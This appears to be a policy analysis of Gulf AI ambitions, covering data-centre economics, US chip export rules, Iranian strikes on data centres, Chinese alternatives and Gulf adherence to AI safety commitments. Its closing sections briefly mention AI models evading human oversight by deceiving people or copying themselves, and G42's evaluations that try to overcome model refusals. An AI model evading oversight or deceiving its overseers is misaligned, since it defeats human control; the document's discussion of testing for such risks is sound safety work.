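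Marks nevertheless thinks that a seller of computing power has a stronger position than an oil exporter, because customers keep their data and models in the seller's data centers and find it costly to move. This fits poorly with his remark that the work of running finished models is easy to move. He is probably right about a bank or ministry with years of records in one place, but a developer like OpenAI, which runs the same model at many sites, could leave much more easily.

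### A shortage or a glut?

Optimists argue that if developers cannot get enough power and permits at home, they will pay well for a ready site, and the Gulf states will earn a true rent on their energy, land and speed. Prices in 2026 lend this some support. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin 2026) reports that Anthropic is renting that American site, which is well under a gigawatt, for $1.25 billion a month. The owner had struggled to use the site for its own models. If a whole gigawatt in Saudi Arabia earned the same amount, $15 billion a year, the profit would be almost $7 billion. Six gigawatts would then bring in about as much as a $20 rise in the oil price.

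Alexander expects demand for computing power to grow even as chips become more efficient, because cheaper computing encourages more use, and he thinks Gulf governments can build power stations faster than American utilities can. He also expects the Gulf to gain from using AI itself. Aramco reported $1.8 billion of value from AI in 2024, more than the profit on a gigawatt in the example above. The IMF's managing director has said AI could raise the Gulf's non-oil output by up to 2.8%. Alexander advises some scepticism about companies' claims for AI, and Aramco's figure is its own estimate. But if it is even half right, Aramco's use of AI matters about as much as Humain's first large campus would.

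Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute wants the Gulf states to pool their AI infrastructure and investment funds. Shared data centers would be easier to fill than those of six national programs, and a joint buyer might get better terms from Nvidia. Alexander sees logic in this and points to earlier cooperation in aviation, shipping and petrochemicals, but he finds no sign of a joint AI project. Such a project seems unlikely soon because Saudi Arabia and the UAE are at odds over oil and Yemen.

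Sceptics expect the shortage to end. *Will demand for data centres continue growing amid the AI boom?* (Bardsley, 2026) reports that some analysts expect demand to level out in the coming years. American builders are speeding up. Giga Energy, the company with the Texas lease, aims to finish its 60 MW site in less than eight months. If supply catches up, tenants can choose where to rent, and a region under missile fire will be among the first places they leave. After the March strikes, Amazon advised its cloud customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* (Zalayat, 2026), a paper for the Israeli research institute INSS, warns that a burst bubble could leave the Gulf with expensive infrastructure and no return.

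The sceptics have the stronger argument over the long run, because high rents attract new builders in every country with spare power. The optimists could still be right for the next few years, which is long enough to pay off a first generation of chips. Humain's early data halls could therefore do very well, but that would not be evidence that its 2034 target makes sense.

### Jobs and benefits for citizens

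Zalayat argues that Gulf rulers present AI as a way to preserve the rentier bargain, because it would bring in new revenue to pay for welfare and create well-paid jobs for citizens. On the figures above, the revenue would pay for only a small part of that welfare. Data centres would do even less to provide the jobs. Bacudo reports 300 construction jobs and 24 permanent ones at the Texas site. At the same ratio of staff to capacity, 6 GW would need about 2,400 permanent staff, while several hundred thousand Saudis reach working age every year. Foreign workers would do most of the construction in the Gulf.

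More jobs could come from companies that use the computing power. Marks contrasts Singapore, which spent thirty years building up universities, design firms and skilled workers around semiconductors, with Ireland, which has hosted big cloud companies for decades but still has little technology of its own. He thinks Saudi Arabia is so far closer to Ireland because it spends much more on infrastructure than on research.

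AI could also take jobs that citizens already have, though Alexander thinks the Gulf is better protected than most regions. Migrants make up most of the private workforce, from 78% in Oman to 99% in Qatar. If AI replaced many of them, they would have to leave, and the host country would avoid mass unemployment among its citizens. Kuwait, which wants to cut the migrant share of its population from 70% to 30%, might welcome this. It would harm the migrants, and landlords and shopkeepers would lose customers.

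This protection does not cover government offices, where many citizens work. Alexander lists clerical posts in public administration among the jobs most exposed to AI. These posts are also one way the state shares out oil income. The UAE says its plan for AI agents will lower operating costs, and if the plan reduces the number of posts, the state can afford to support its few citizens. Alexander thinks the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait are rich enough to pay their citizens generous basic incomes.

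Zalayat also argues that a successful AI industry needs highly educated specialists whose skills are in demand abroad and whose loyalty a ruler cannot buy with a clerk's salary. In the UAE and Qatar, many will be foreigners, so the state will depend on people who have no part in the rentier bargain and can leave in a crisis. Tech recruiters reported a sharp drop in vacancies and applications after the war began.

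Saudi Arabia has the hardest choice, because it has many citizens to support and a budget in deficit. Automating clerical work saves little on salaries if the government keeps the clerks, but if it stops hiring, young Saudis lose a benefit their parents had. The government would probably keep the clerks, judging by how soon it restored the allowances it suspended in 2016.

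## How far do the programs depend on the United States?

Gulf governments can pay their public employees without outside permission, but Washington decides whether they can buy advanced AI chips. Nvidia and AMD, Humain's two main chip suppliers, are American, and so are most of the cloud companies, model developers and customers in the Gulf's plans. The Gulf states also depend on American arms and bases. The US Navy's Fifth Fleet is based in Bahrain, the largest American air base in the region is at Al Udeid in Qatar, and American forces also use bases in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

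The 2026 war linked the two kinds of dependence. Iran damaged American-owned data centres in the Gulf, and four months later Washington gave the UAE easier access to chips, citing the UAE's help in the war.

### Two fears about an ally

In a 1984 article, *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that come with relying on an ally. One is abandonment, in which the ally leaves the alliance or fails to help in a crisis. The other is entrapment, in which the ally drags the country into a war over interests the country does not share. Guarding against one makes the other more likely. A country that backs its ally on everything gives the ally good reason to defend it, but also encourages the ally to take risks with an enemy. Keeping its distance lets the country avoid the ally's wars but may leave it without help. In Snyder's account,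 the partner that needs the alliance more usually fears abandonment more.

For years the Gulf states mainly feared that the United States would abandon them. In 2019 drones knocked out nearly half of Saudi oil production, and President Trump did not retaliate with force. In September 2025 Israel, another American partner, bombed Hamas officials in Qatar despite the American base there. Trump then signed an order promising to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States.

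The war with Iran was closer to entrapment. Joseph Farsakh writes in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* that Washington did not meaningfully consult Gulf governments before the strikes began, and that Amazon facilities serving Gulf banks and government offices were also processing targeting data for the American military.

Snyder's two fears, abandonment and entrapment, also apply to chips. Washington could abandon a Gulf AI program by refusing export licences. It could entrap the program by making it give up Chinese partners, or by making its buildings targets for attack.

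### How the chip rules changed from 2023

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies could still try to get them through other countries, so a year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, including all six Gulf states, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Officials could then attach conditions to licences to keep American chips and models from China and other rivals.

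G42 had Huawei equipment in its data centres and shares in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Phenomenal World traces the decision to secret talks with the Commerce Department. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, in a deal that gave Microsoft's president a board seat and included binding security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. These terms applied only to G42, and the UAE continued to work with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology.

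In autumn 2024 the US Commerce Department began letting foreign data centres qualify in advance to receive chips. According to the American trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an operator that met strict standards for physical and computer security could receive them under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences.

The Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the AI diffusion rule, in its last week in office in January 2025. The rule let close allies buy advanced chips freely and blocked almost all sales to countries such as China. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, could import no more than about 50,000 advanced chips each by the end of 2027 unless their companies won special approval. With servers and cooling, 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 70 MW, roughly a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage.

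The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg put the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, with an exception for some companies. An American developer that wanted to run its best model in Abu Dhabi would therefore have needed permission or the exception.

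Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, the day he landed in Riyadh and two days before companies had to comply. The withdrawal removed the national caps but left the older licence requirement for the Gulf in place, so rulers now had to bargain with Washington deal by deal.

### From announced chips to licensed chips

In May 2025, Saudi Arabia secured 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and press reports said the UAE might import 500,000 advanced chips a year. The licences came six months later, on 19 November, when the US Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300 chips for each of G42 and Humain, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). Earlier that day, Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its licence covered about 6% of them.

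In a CSIS analysis of the approvals written before the war, Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin say both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. The UAE must also invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home, according to Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy*. Press reports in autumn 2025 said the Commerce Department was holding back licences until Abu Dhabi had settled its American investments.

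Matching the full 5 GW campus would mean building another 5 GW in the United States. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $150 billion, though partners and lenders could supply much of the money. The matching condition should not delay the first stage, because G42 already has four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). But the condition puts a lot of Emirati money where a future American government could freeze it.

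The UAE and Qatar also signed Pax Silica, a State Department declaration on AI and the security of its supply chains. It is a political statement and gives nobody a right to chips. Signing it let both states show Washington which side they were on without giving up much.

### The UAE's special status

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into A:5, a group of close partners that face lighter export controls. The text is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It credits the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the new access as a reward for military aid. Chips still need a licence unless the buyer and every end user are approved:

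- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can import advanced chips without a licence. Companies that the state owns cannot use this permission.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI can do the same, as can their subsidiaries. Their permission has no end date.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, have the same access until 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again.
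- MGX does not have licence-free access, but the department intends to review licence applications involving it favourably.

The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. If G42 became one, it could keep its licence-free access, but Abu Dhabi's national AI company would be subject to American law, and Sheikh Tahnoon might have to accept limits on his control. If G42 stays Emirati, it will have to satisfy American officials again in the spring.

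The campus could probably continue either way, because Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have their own permission. The July rule gives less protection to the cloud business of G42, Abu Dhabi's own company, than to American companies' operations in the emirate.

Critics thought Washington had given too much. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States received in return. The rule's justification lists the UAE's help in the war and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. But the UAE had already given that help and had promised much of its new investment a year earlier, so Washington gave up bargaining power without a clear new concession. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi,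 called some commentary on the rule inaccurate and that the company expects the new status to strengthen AI security. The department keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and the separate ban on prohibited users still applies.

### Did Saudi Arabia face the same demands?

Humain accepted security and reporting terms like G42's. In other respects Washington has asked less of Saudi Arabia and given it less.

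| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese suppliers | G42 removed Huawei chips and gave up Chinese shares | Humain has said it will not buy Huawei equipment; other state companies use Chinese technology |
| Investment in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years, with data centres to match those at home | Up to $1 trillion pledged; no known matching rule for data centres |
| Pax Silica | Signed | Not among the first ten signatories |
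| Licences in late 2026 | Approved buyers need none | Still required |

*Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE was the first Arab country to join the US export-control group A:5. Saudi Arabia's Humain must therefore still ask Washington for permission for its own chips. This gives Washington more control over Humain than over the Abu Dhabi campus, even though the UAE made the larger concessions.

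The difference between G42 and Humain may come from timing as much as trust. G42 cut its Chinese ties when Washington was refusing chips to companies that kept them. Humain began in May 2025 with American suppliers and had no Chinese hardware to remove.

### Washington's own commitment problem

American policy on Gulf chips changed four times between January 2025 and November 2026. The July 2026 rule took effect without a period for public comment, because American law exempts export controls from that requirement. A later Commerce secretary could reverse it as quickly. Gulf rulers cannot bind themselves to a policy, and their AI programs depend on a supplier that also has trouble doing so.

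The fourth change came on 16 November. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. According to *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (Inquisitr, 2026), exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that provides such companies with more than roughly 750 H100s' worth of computing power. At the time, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provided computing power to Chinese firms, was under investigation over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over his ties to one of its former executives.

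Those 750 chips would need about 1 MW. Renting even 1% of a 100 MW hall to Chinese firms could therefore bring the whole site under the new rule. It is now almost impossible for any site with American chips to serve the Chinese customers Marks thought would come naturally to the Gulf. Five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now face extra licensing because of a high risk of diversion, but none is a Gulf state.

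Members of Congress used the scandal to press for stricter chip laws. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but check more carefully who uses its chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute was less worried, because the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments. Those agreements protect the deals from a change of chief executive at Nvidia, but not from a change of US president in January 2029, a year before Humain's 3 GW target is due.

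### Data centres under fire

Iran hit Amazon's data centres in early March 2026, days after the war began. Atalan, in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, describes direct strikes on two sites in the UAE and a drone strike near one in Bahrain that damaged equipment and disrupted the power supply. An April strike damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation again, and shrapnel from an interception over Dubai hit an Oracle building.

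Cloud companies divide each region into several separate sites so that customers can keep working if one fails. Amazon has three such sites in the UAE, and losing two at once largely defeated that protection. Banks, payment companies and consumer services lost access. Some Amazon services were still disrupted in September, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

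Iran then published a list of 29 targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate and showed the site on a map next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. Iran justified the list by calling the facilities military infrastructure. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) says that data centres doing military work have an ambiguous status under the laws of war. Farsakh's point about targeting data suggests that some of Amazon's sites were among them.

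By mid-March, the physical damage had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres, and their operators had moved the major workloads elsewhere, according to the research firm DC Byte, cited by Semafor. Customers still looked for alternatives. Atalan reports that Indian data-centre companies received inquiries for up to 500 MW within a couple of weeks. These inquiries may not become contracts, but 500 MW is about half of the capacity that the whole Gulf had installed or under construction at the end of 2024.

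Soliman thinks the Gulf states can defend their data centres. By his figures, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones got through. Air defences therefore stopped about 95% of the drones, but if each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, an attack by 20 on a single site has a 64% chance of landing at least one. At Stargate UAE's price, a 100 MW hall costs about $3 billion, far more than 20 drones.

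### Splitting up the Abu Dhabi campus

The redesign that Reuters reported in September responds to this problem by replacing a single campus with smaller sites that may be partly underground. Reuters' sources included an American official and a Western diplomat. According to Stan, planners have also discussed jamming drones electronically, using blast-resistant concrete and putting the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Stan's headline presents the split into smaller sites as settled, although the government may not have approved it.

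Several small sites would limit the damage from any single attack, but they would need more grid connections, guards and air defences. Soliman points out that defending a few points is usually easier than defending a whole country, and a network of sites across the UAE would lose some of that advantage.

Building underground would be expensive, at more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, according to Semafor. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 4 million square feet of buildings for 1.2 GW. At the same density, the structure for a gigawatt underground would cost at least $6.7 billion, more than a fifth of the $30 billion for Stargate UAE. Some of that money would have gone to ordinary buildings anyway, and construction may be cheaper in the UAE.

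Splitting the site also makes the campus less suited to training very large models, which works best when all the chips are close together. Running a finished model for millions of users does not require that, so a dispersed network would suit G42's plan to sell AI services abroad better than it would suit a developer that wanted a single huge training site.

G42 already builds outside Abu Dhabi. According to Nagraj, its data-centre company, Khazna, is about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, a small emirate north of Dubai. Khazna planned that site before the war, so it is not evidence that the redesign has begun. The redesign also cannot move the first 200 MW of the original campus, which are already beside the air base.

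### What the war changes

Soliman argues that the war left the Gulf's capital, energy and location intact, and that state investors with long horizons do not withdraw because one missile gets through. He compares the Gulf with Ukraine, whose defence industry grew under bombardment, and with Taiwan, whose chip industry grew under threat of invasion. At a conference in May, Yousef al-Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said of American technology, "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying".

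The Gulf differs from Ukraine and Taiwan in ways that weaken the comparisons. Ukraine needed drones to survive, and China has never carried out its threats against Taiwan. The Gulf has to persuade foreign companies to choose a region that an enemy has already attacked. Soliman concedes that the large cloud companies answer to shareholders and take fewer risks than Abu Dhabi. Gulf money also covers only part of the cost.

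His argument about location is stronger when the Gulf is compared with Virginia than with India. He estimates that a signal takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 from the American east coast. A data centre in Mumbai would be faster still for Indian users, and Gulf customers have already been asking Indian operators for space.

Farsakh expects Gulf governments to seek more independence from Washington because their ties to it made them targets. He argues that Iran attacked the UAE, the closest American and Israeli partner, more fiercely than it attacked Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which had kept more distance. But that distance gave limited protection to Qatar, which has a large American base. Iranian strikes stopped gas production at Ras Laffan, and Qatar was on the list of technology targets.

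Farsakh and Soliman disagree more about diplomacy than data centres, since Farsakh does not expect Gulf governments to move their technology investments elsewhere. Since the war began, the UAE has moved closer to the United States. Saudi Arabia has also added American partners, and Qatar's fund and Brookfield have kept their $20 billion venture. Snyder would have expected this of states that need their ally more than it needs them. Farsakh's prediction could still prove right after the war, when Gulf rulers need American missiles less urgently.

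Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations offered another reason to keep spending. He argued in *Foreign Policy* in February 2026, the month the war began, that AI investment helps secure American protection because Washington will defend a region more readily if American companies own billions of dollars of equipment there. In Snyder's terms, the investment guards against abandonment.

The war gives Cook's argument mixed support. Gulf investments did not give their owners a say in whether the war happened, and American equipment attracted attacks as well as protection. But the UAE got better access to chips after helping in the war, so Abu Dhabi has reason to believe that the United States rewards loyalty. If protection is part of what the money buys, the programs could survive poor commercial returns, but they would be more exposed than ordinary investments to a change in American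 foreign policy.

### What leverage does the Gulf have?

Gulf state investors own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Phenomenal World reports that Gulf funding for American AI companies rose fivefold in 2024 and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has sought $50 billion or more from the region's largest funds since early 2026. No Gulf investor is known to have a seat on a developer's board.

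Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained how such investors might gain influence anyway. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which *WIRED* published, Amodei said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar because staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf capital. He admitted the money would probably enrich dictators and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

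Amodei thought the danger lay in future funding rounds, because a company hoping for more money finds it harder to refuse an investor's other requests. He wanted the investments to be purely financial and still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf. He also denied being hypocritical, arguing that a company can favour a ban for everyone and do what its competitors do if the ban fails. Two months later, Qatar's fund was a significant investor in Anthropic's $13 billion round.

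His reasoning also shows the limits of Gulf leverage. An investor has most influence before it pays. Once the fund has invested, the developer can spend the money, and the fund can only hold or sell its shares. Western oil companies lost their bargaining power over Gulf governments in much the same way after they built the wells. Gulf funds can keep their influence only by continuing to offer money, which gets harder when oil income falls.

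Reported business ties with the Trump family are a more disputed source of influence. Phenomenal World reports that shortly before Trump's second inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company led by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX later bought a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1 (a digital token that its issuer backs with dollars or safe assets). The $2 billion went to Binance, but World Liberty could earn interest on the reserves, which at 4% would be $80 million a year while the tokens were in use.

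The White House has said that Trump's assets are in a trust run by his children and that he has no conflict of interest. Trump has said that his sons handle the business and that he did not know about the investment. World Liberty has denied any connection with chip policy. A *New York Times* investigation in 2025 found no evidence of an explicit exchange of one deal for the other. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the July rule's favourable treatment of MGX and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

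Washington had other reasons to favour the UAE, including the war and the contest with China, so the chip rules might be much the same without these ties. But the ties could end the arrangement sooner, because a Democratic administration would have a political motive to review chip access that its supporters associate with the Trump family. Abu Dhabi's program may therefore depend on political support in Washington as well as at home.

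### The Chinese alternative

Chinese companies sold telecoms networks, cloud services and smart-city systems to the Gulf before the American AI deals began. Calabrese, in *AI and the U.S.-Gulf Tech Axis*, says the Chinese packages were affordable and quick to install and came with few political conditions, while Washington mainly offered warnings. Gulf officials told their American critics that contracts and cybersecurity measures kept the Chinese systems apart from the American ones. Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023, and Alibaba provides cloud services in Dubai and, through a joint venture, in Saudi Arabia.

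Models are the easiest part to replace. Aramco has installed models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in its Dammam data centres, according to Phenomenal World. In 2025 MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi AI university, and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone can download these models and run them on American chips, and the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy. They would protect Gulf governments if an American company withdrew its own models.

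American technology is harder to avoid in servers. Alat, a PIF company, has a $2 billion venture with the Chinese manufacturer Lenovo to make them in Saudi Arabia, but AI servers need AI chips, and the best ones are American. Humain has reduced its dependence on Nvidia by using AMD chips with Cisco networking equipment, which now serve customers in the kingdom and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Because AMD and Cisco are also American, this helps if Nvidia runs short of chips but not if Washington stops issuing export licences.

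Huawei is the main Chinese alternative for chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a third of what Humain later planned to buy from Nvidia alone. Chinese customers would want most of them. The Commerce Department had warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips could break American export rules. A Gulf company that bought them in quantity might therefore lose its American supply before it had enough Chinese chips to replace it.

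Yacoubian and Zabin, in their CSIS analysis, call China a viable alternative for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It is viable for models and government services, but not for renting gigawatts of data center capacity to Western companies, which want American chips and could not easily move their work onto Huawei's. Still, even an inferior alternative can help in negotiations. Miller and Wright (2025) argue in *US-China AI Competition in the Arab Gulf* that the United States uses military AI to bind the Gulf states to it, China uses technology to win them away, and the rivalry gives the Gulf states more freedom to choose. Saudi Arabia has kept more of that freedom than the UAE, whose ambassador has publicly ruled out hedging.

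If Washington stopped licensing chips for Humain in 2027, the chips already in Saudi Arabia would keep working for several years. Aramco and the ministries could run Chinese or Saudi models on them. Humain's American customers would have little reason to stay once newer chips were available elsewhere, and banks would probably stop lending for data centers without tenants. Humain could survive by supplying AI services to the Saudi state, but that would use perhaps a few hundred megawatts of its planned 3 GW.

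## Do the Gulf states follow Western AI safety norms, and what holds them to it?

US chip licences require G42 and Humain to secure their hardware and report on it. No published term requires either company to test its own models for dangerous abilities, or limits how a Gulf government may use AI on the people it rules. "Western AI norms" can mean hardware security, model testing or limits on government use, and the Gulf states' record on them is very uneven.

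### Chips, dangerous models and rights

The US government attaches technology-protection conditions to American chips and models to keep them from China and other rivals. A company breaks these conditions by reselling chips, renting computing power to a banned customer, or letting someone steal a model's weights. The government can punish a breach by refusing the next licence.

Frontier safety commitments are promises, most of them voluntary, by governments or developers to test the most capable AI models for severe risks and act on the results. The usual fears are that a model will help an amateur make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks or escape its developer's control.

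Rights-based limits restrict what anyone may do to people with AI, however capable the model is. The best-known examples are in the European Union's AI Act. Since February 2025 the EU has banned social scoring and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet. It also allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes.

A country can respect one kind of norm and ignore another. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could keep every chip away from China while running facial recognition on every street in the emirate. Company safety policies and Washington's demands overlap mainly on security. METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 11 of 12 published company safety policies included protecting model weights from theft. Washington wants the same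 protection for different reasons.

### Western governments want different things

The EU has written some frontier safety norms into law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The United States has no equivalent federal law, although California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Federal officials have relied mainly on voluntary arrangements and export controls.

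The split also shows at international AI summits. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed a call for open, inclusive and ethical AI in February 2025 and that the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The United States endorsed a softer text in New Delhi a year later. In November 2026 it did not join the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced models organised by French President Macron, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

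Western developers, like their governments, differ on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest grade to Anthropic and failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Gulf investors own shares in both Anthropic and xAI.

A Gulf government that met every US demand on AI would still fall short of EU law, and neither the United States nor the European Union accepts the other's standards.

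### What the Gulf governments signed

The table shows which states joined the five main international statements on AI safety. The United States and China are there for comparison.

| State | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
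| Qatar | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kuwait | No | No | No | No | No |
| Oman | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bahrain | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Saudi Arabia has the same record as the United States in all five columns. This could be a coincidence, since five is a small sample and a government can miss a summit statement for ordinary reasons. The UAE differed from the United States once, in Paris in 2025. Qatar, which owns shares in Anthropic and has its own national AI company, has signed none of the five.

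The early texts contained more about severe risks. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to build risk-based policies. They also accepted that national approaches might differ, so each signer decides what the resolution requires.

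Ministers went further in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU recognised two examples of severe risk: models that give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves. In time for the next summit in France, the ministers promised to work out shared thresholds at which such abilities become unacceptable without safeguards.

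The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains no safety thresholds. Its one short paragraph on safety praises the earlier AI summits and notes the voluntary commitments companies had made there. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are hardly to blame for this, because the host governments wrote the agenda.

The New Delhi Declaration commits its signers to even less. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) describes its initiatives as voluntary, and its passage on secure AI recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week stronger on investment than on binding commitments. The endorsers include the United States, Israel and Iran, which were at war nine days after the summit, and a text that all three could accept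 was never likely to constrain Saudi Arabia, the UAE or Oman much.

Gulf governments have also not been part of the more technical cooperation. Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024) reports that the G7, the EU, Singapore, Australia and South Korea backed a separate leaders' declaration in Seoul. Those talks led to an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Its ten founding members in November 2024 included Kenya and Singapore but no Gulf state. Governments use the network, which now has "measurement" and "evaluation" in its name instead of "safety", to compare how they test models. A government that signs declarations but has no testing institute has to trust the developers' own results.

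### Bahrain and the Paris Call

Signers of the Paris Call promise more than signers in New Delhi did. According to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose what their models can do, support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and be able to shut their models down. Governments promise secure channels through which employees can report dangers without fear of retaliation. All signers promise to share information on serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

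The two published lists of signers differ. The Dutch government names nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc counts six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Japan's Sakana AI. Both lists include Bahrain but no other Gulf government and no Gulf company, so G42, which joined a similar promise in 2024, did not join this one.

Bahrain has no national AI company comparable to G42 or Humain, so the duties on frontier developers place no burden on it. Its promise to protect whistleblowers would be harder to keep. Bahrain joined the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights in 2006, but in 2011 it jailed many leaders of that year's uprising.

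### G42's safety framework

Two Abu Dhabi organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), were among the first sixteen signers of the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), announced in Seoul that May. TII is a government research body that develops the Falcon language models. The signers agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

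G42 published its framework on time. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company wrote the framework with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit, and presented it in Paris in February 2025. METR checked company policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, rules on when to test and conditions for halting development. It found all nine in only six policies, those of G42, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and six of the nine in xAI's. METR is not a neutral judge, because it helped write G42's policy, but it checked only whether each element was present.

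G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, watches for two dangerous abilities in its models, biological threats and offensive hacking. A model would cross the biological threshold if it could help someone with introductory biology training develop a weapon, or help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, a summary on the company's site, lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". Nine months earlier, the UAE's ministers had agreed in Seoul that evading human oversight could pose a severe risk, so G42 left out half of what the government had recognised. Meta's policy also omits the risk of models evading oversight.

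G42 starts testing a new model by comparing it with one that has already been tested thoroughly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the G42 model answers 40% of the questions on a public biology test, while an American model that its developer has found to be well below the danger threshold answers 60%. G42 may then presume that its own model is safe on biology and stop testing for that risk. If the G42 model answered 70%, the company could not presume this. Unless preliminary tests ruled out a dangerous ability, it would have to study the model in depth, trying to draw out everything the model can do by fine-tuning it, overcoming its refusals and giving it tools. G42 may also test Arabic and Hindi models in those languages, which is sensible because safeguards trained in English often work less well in others.

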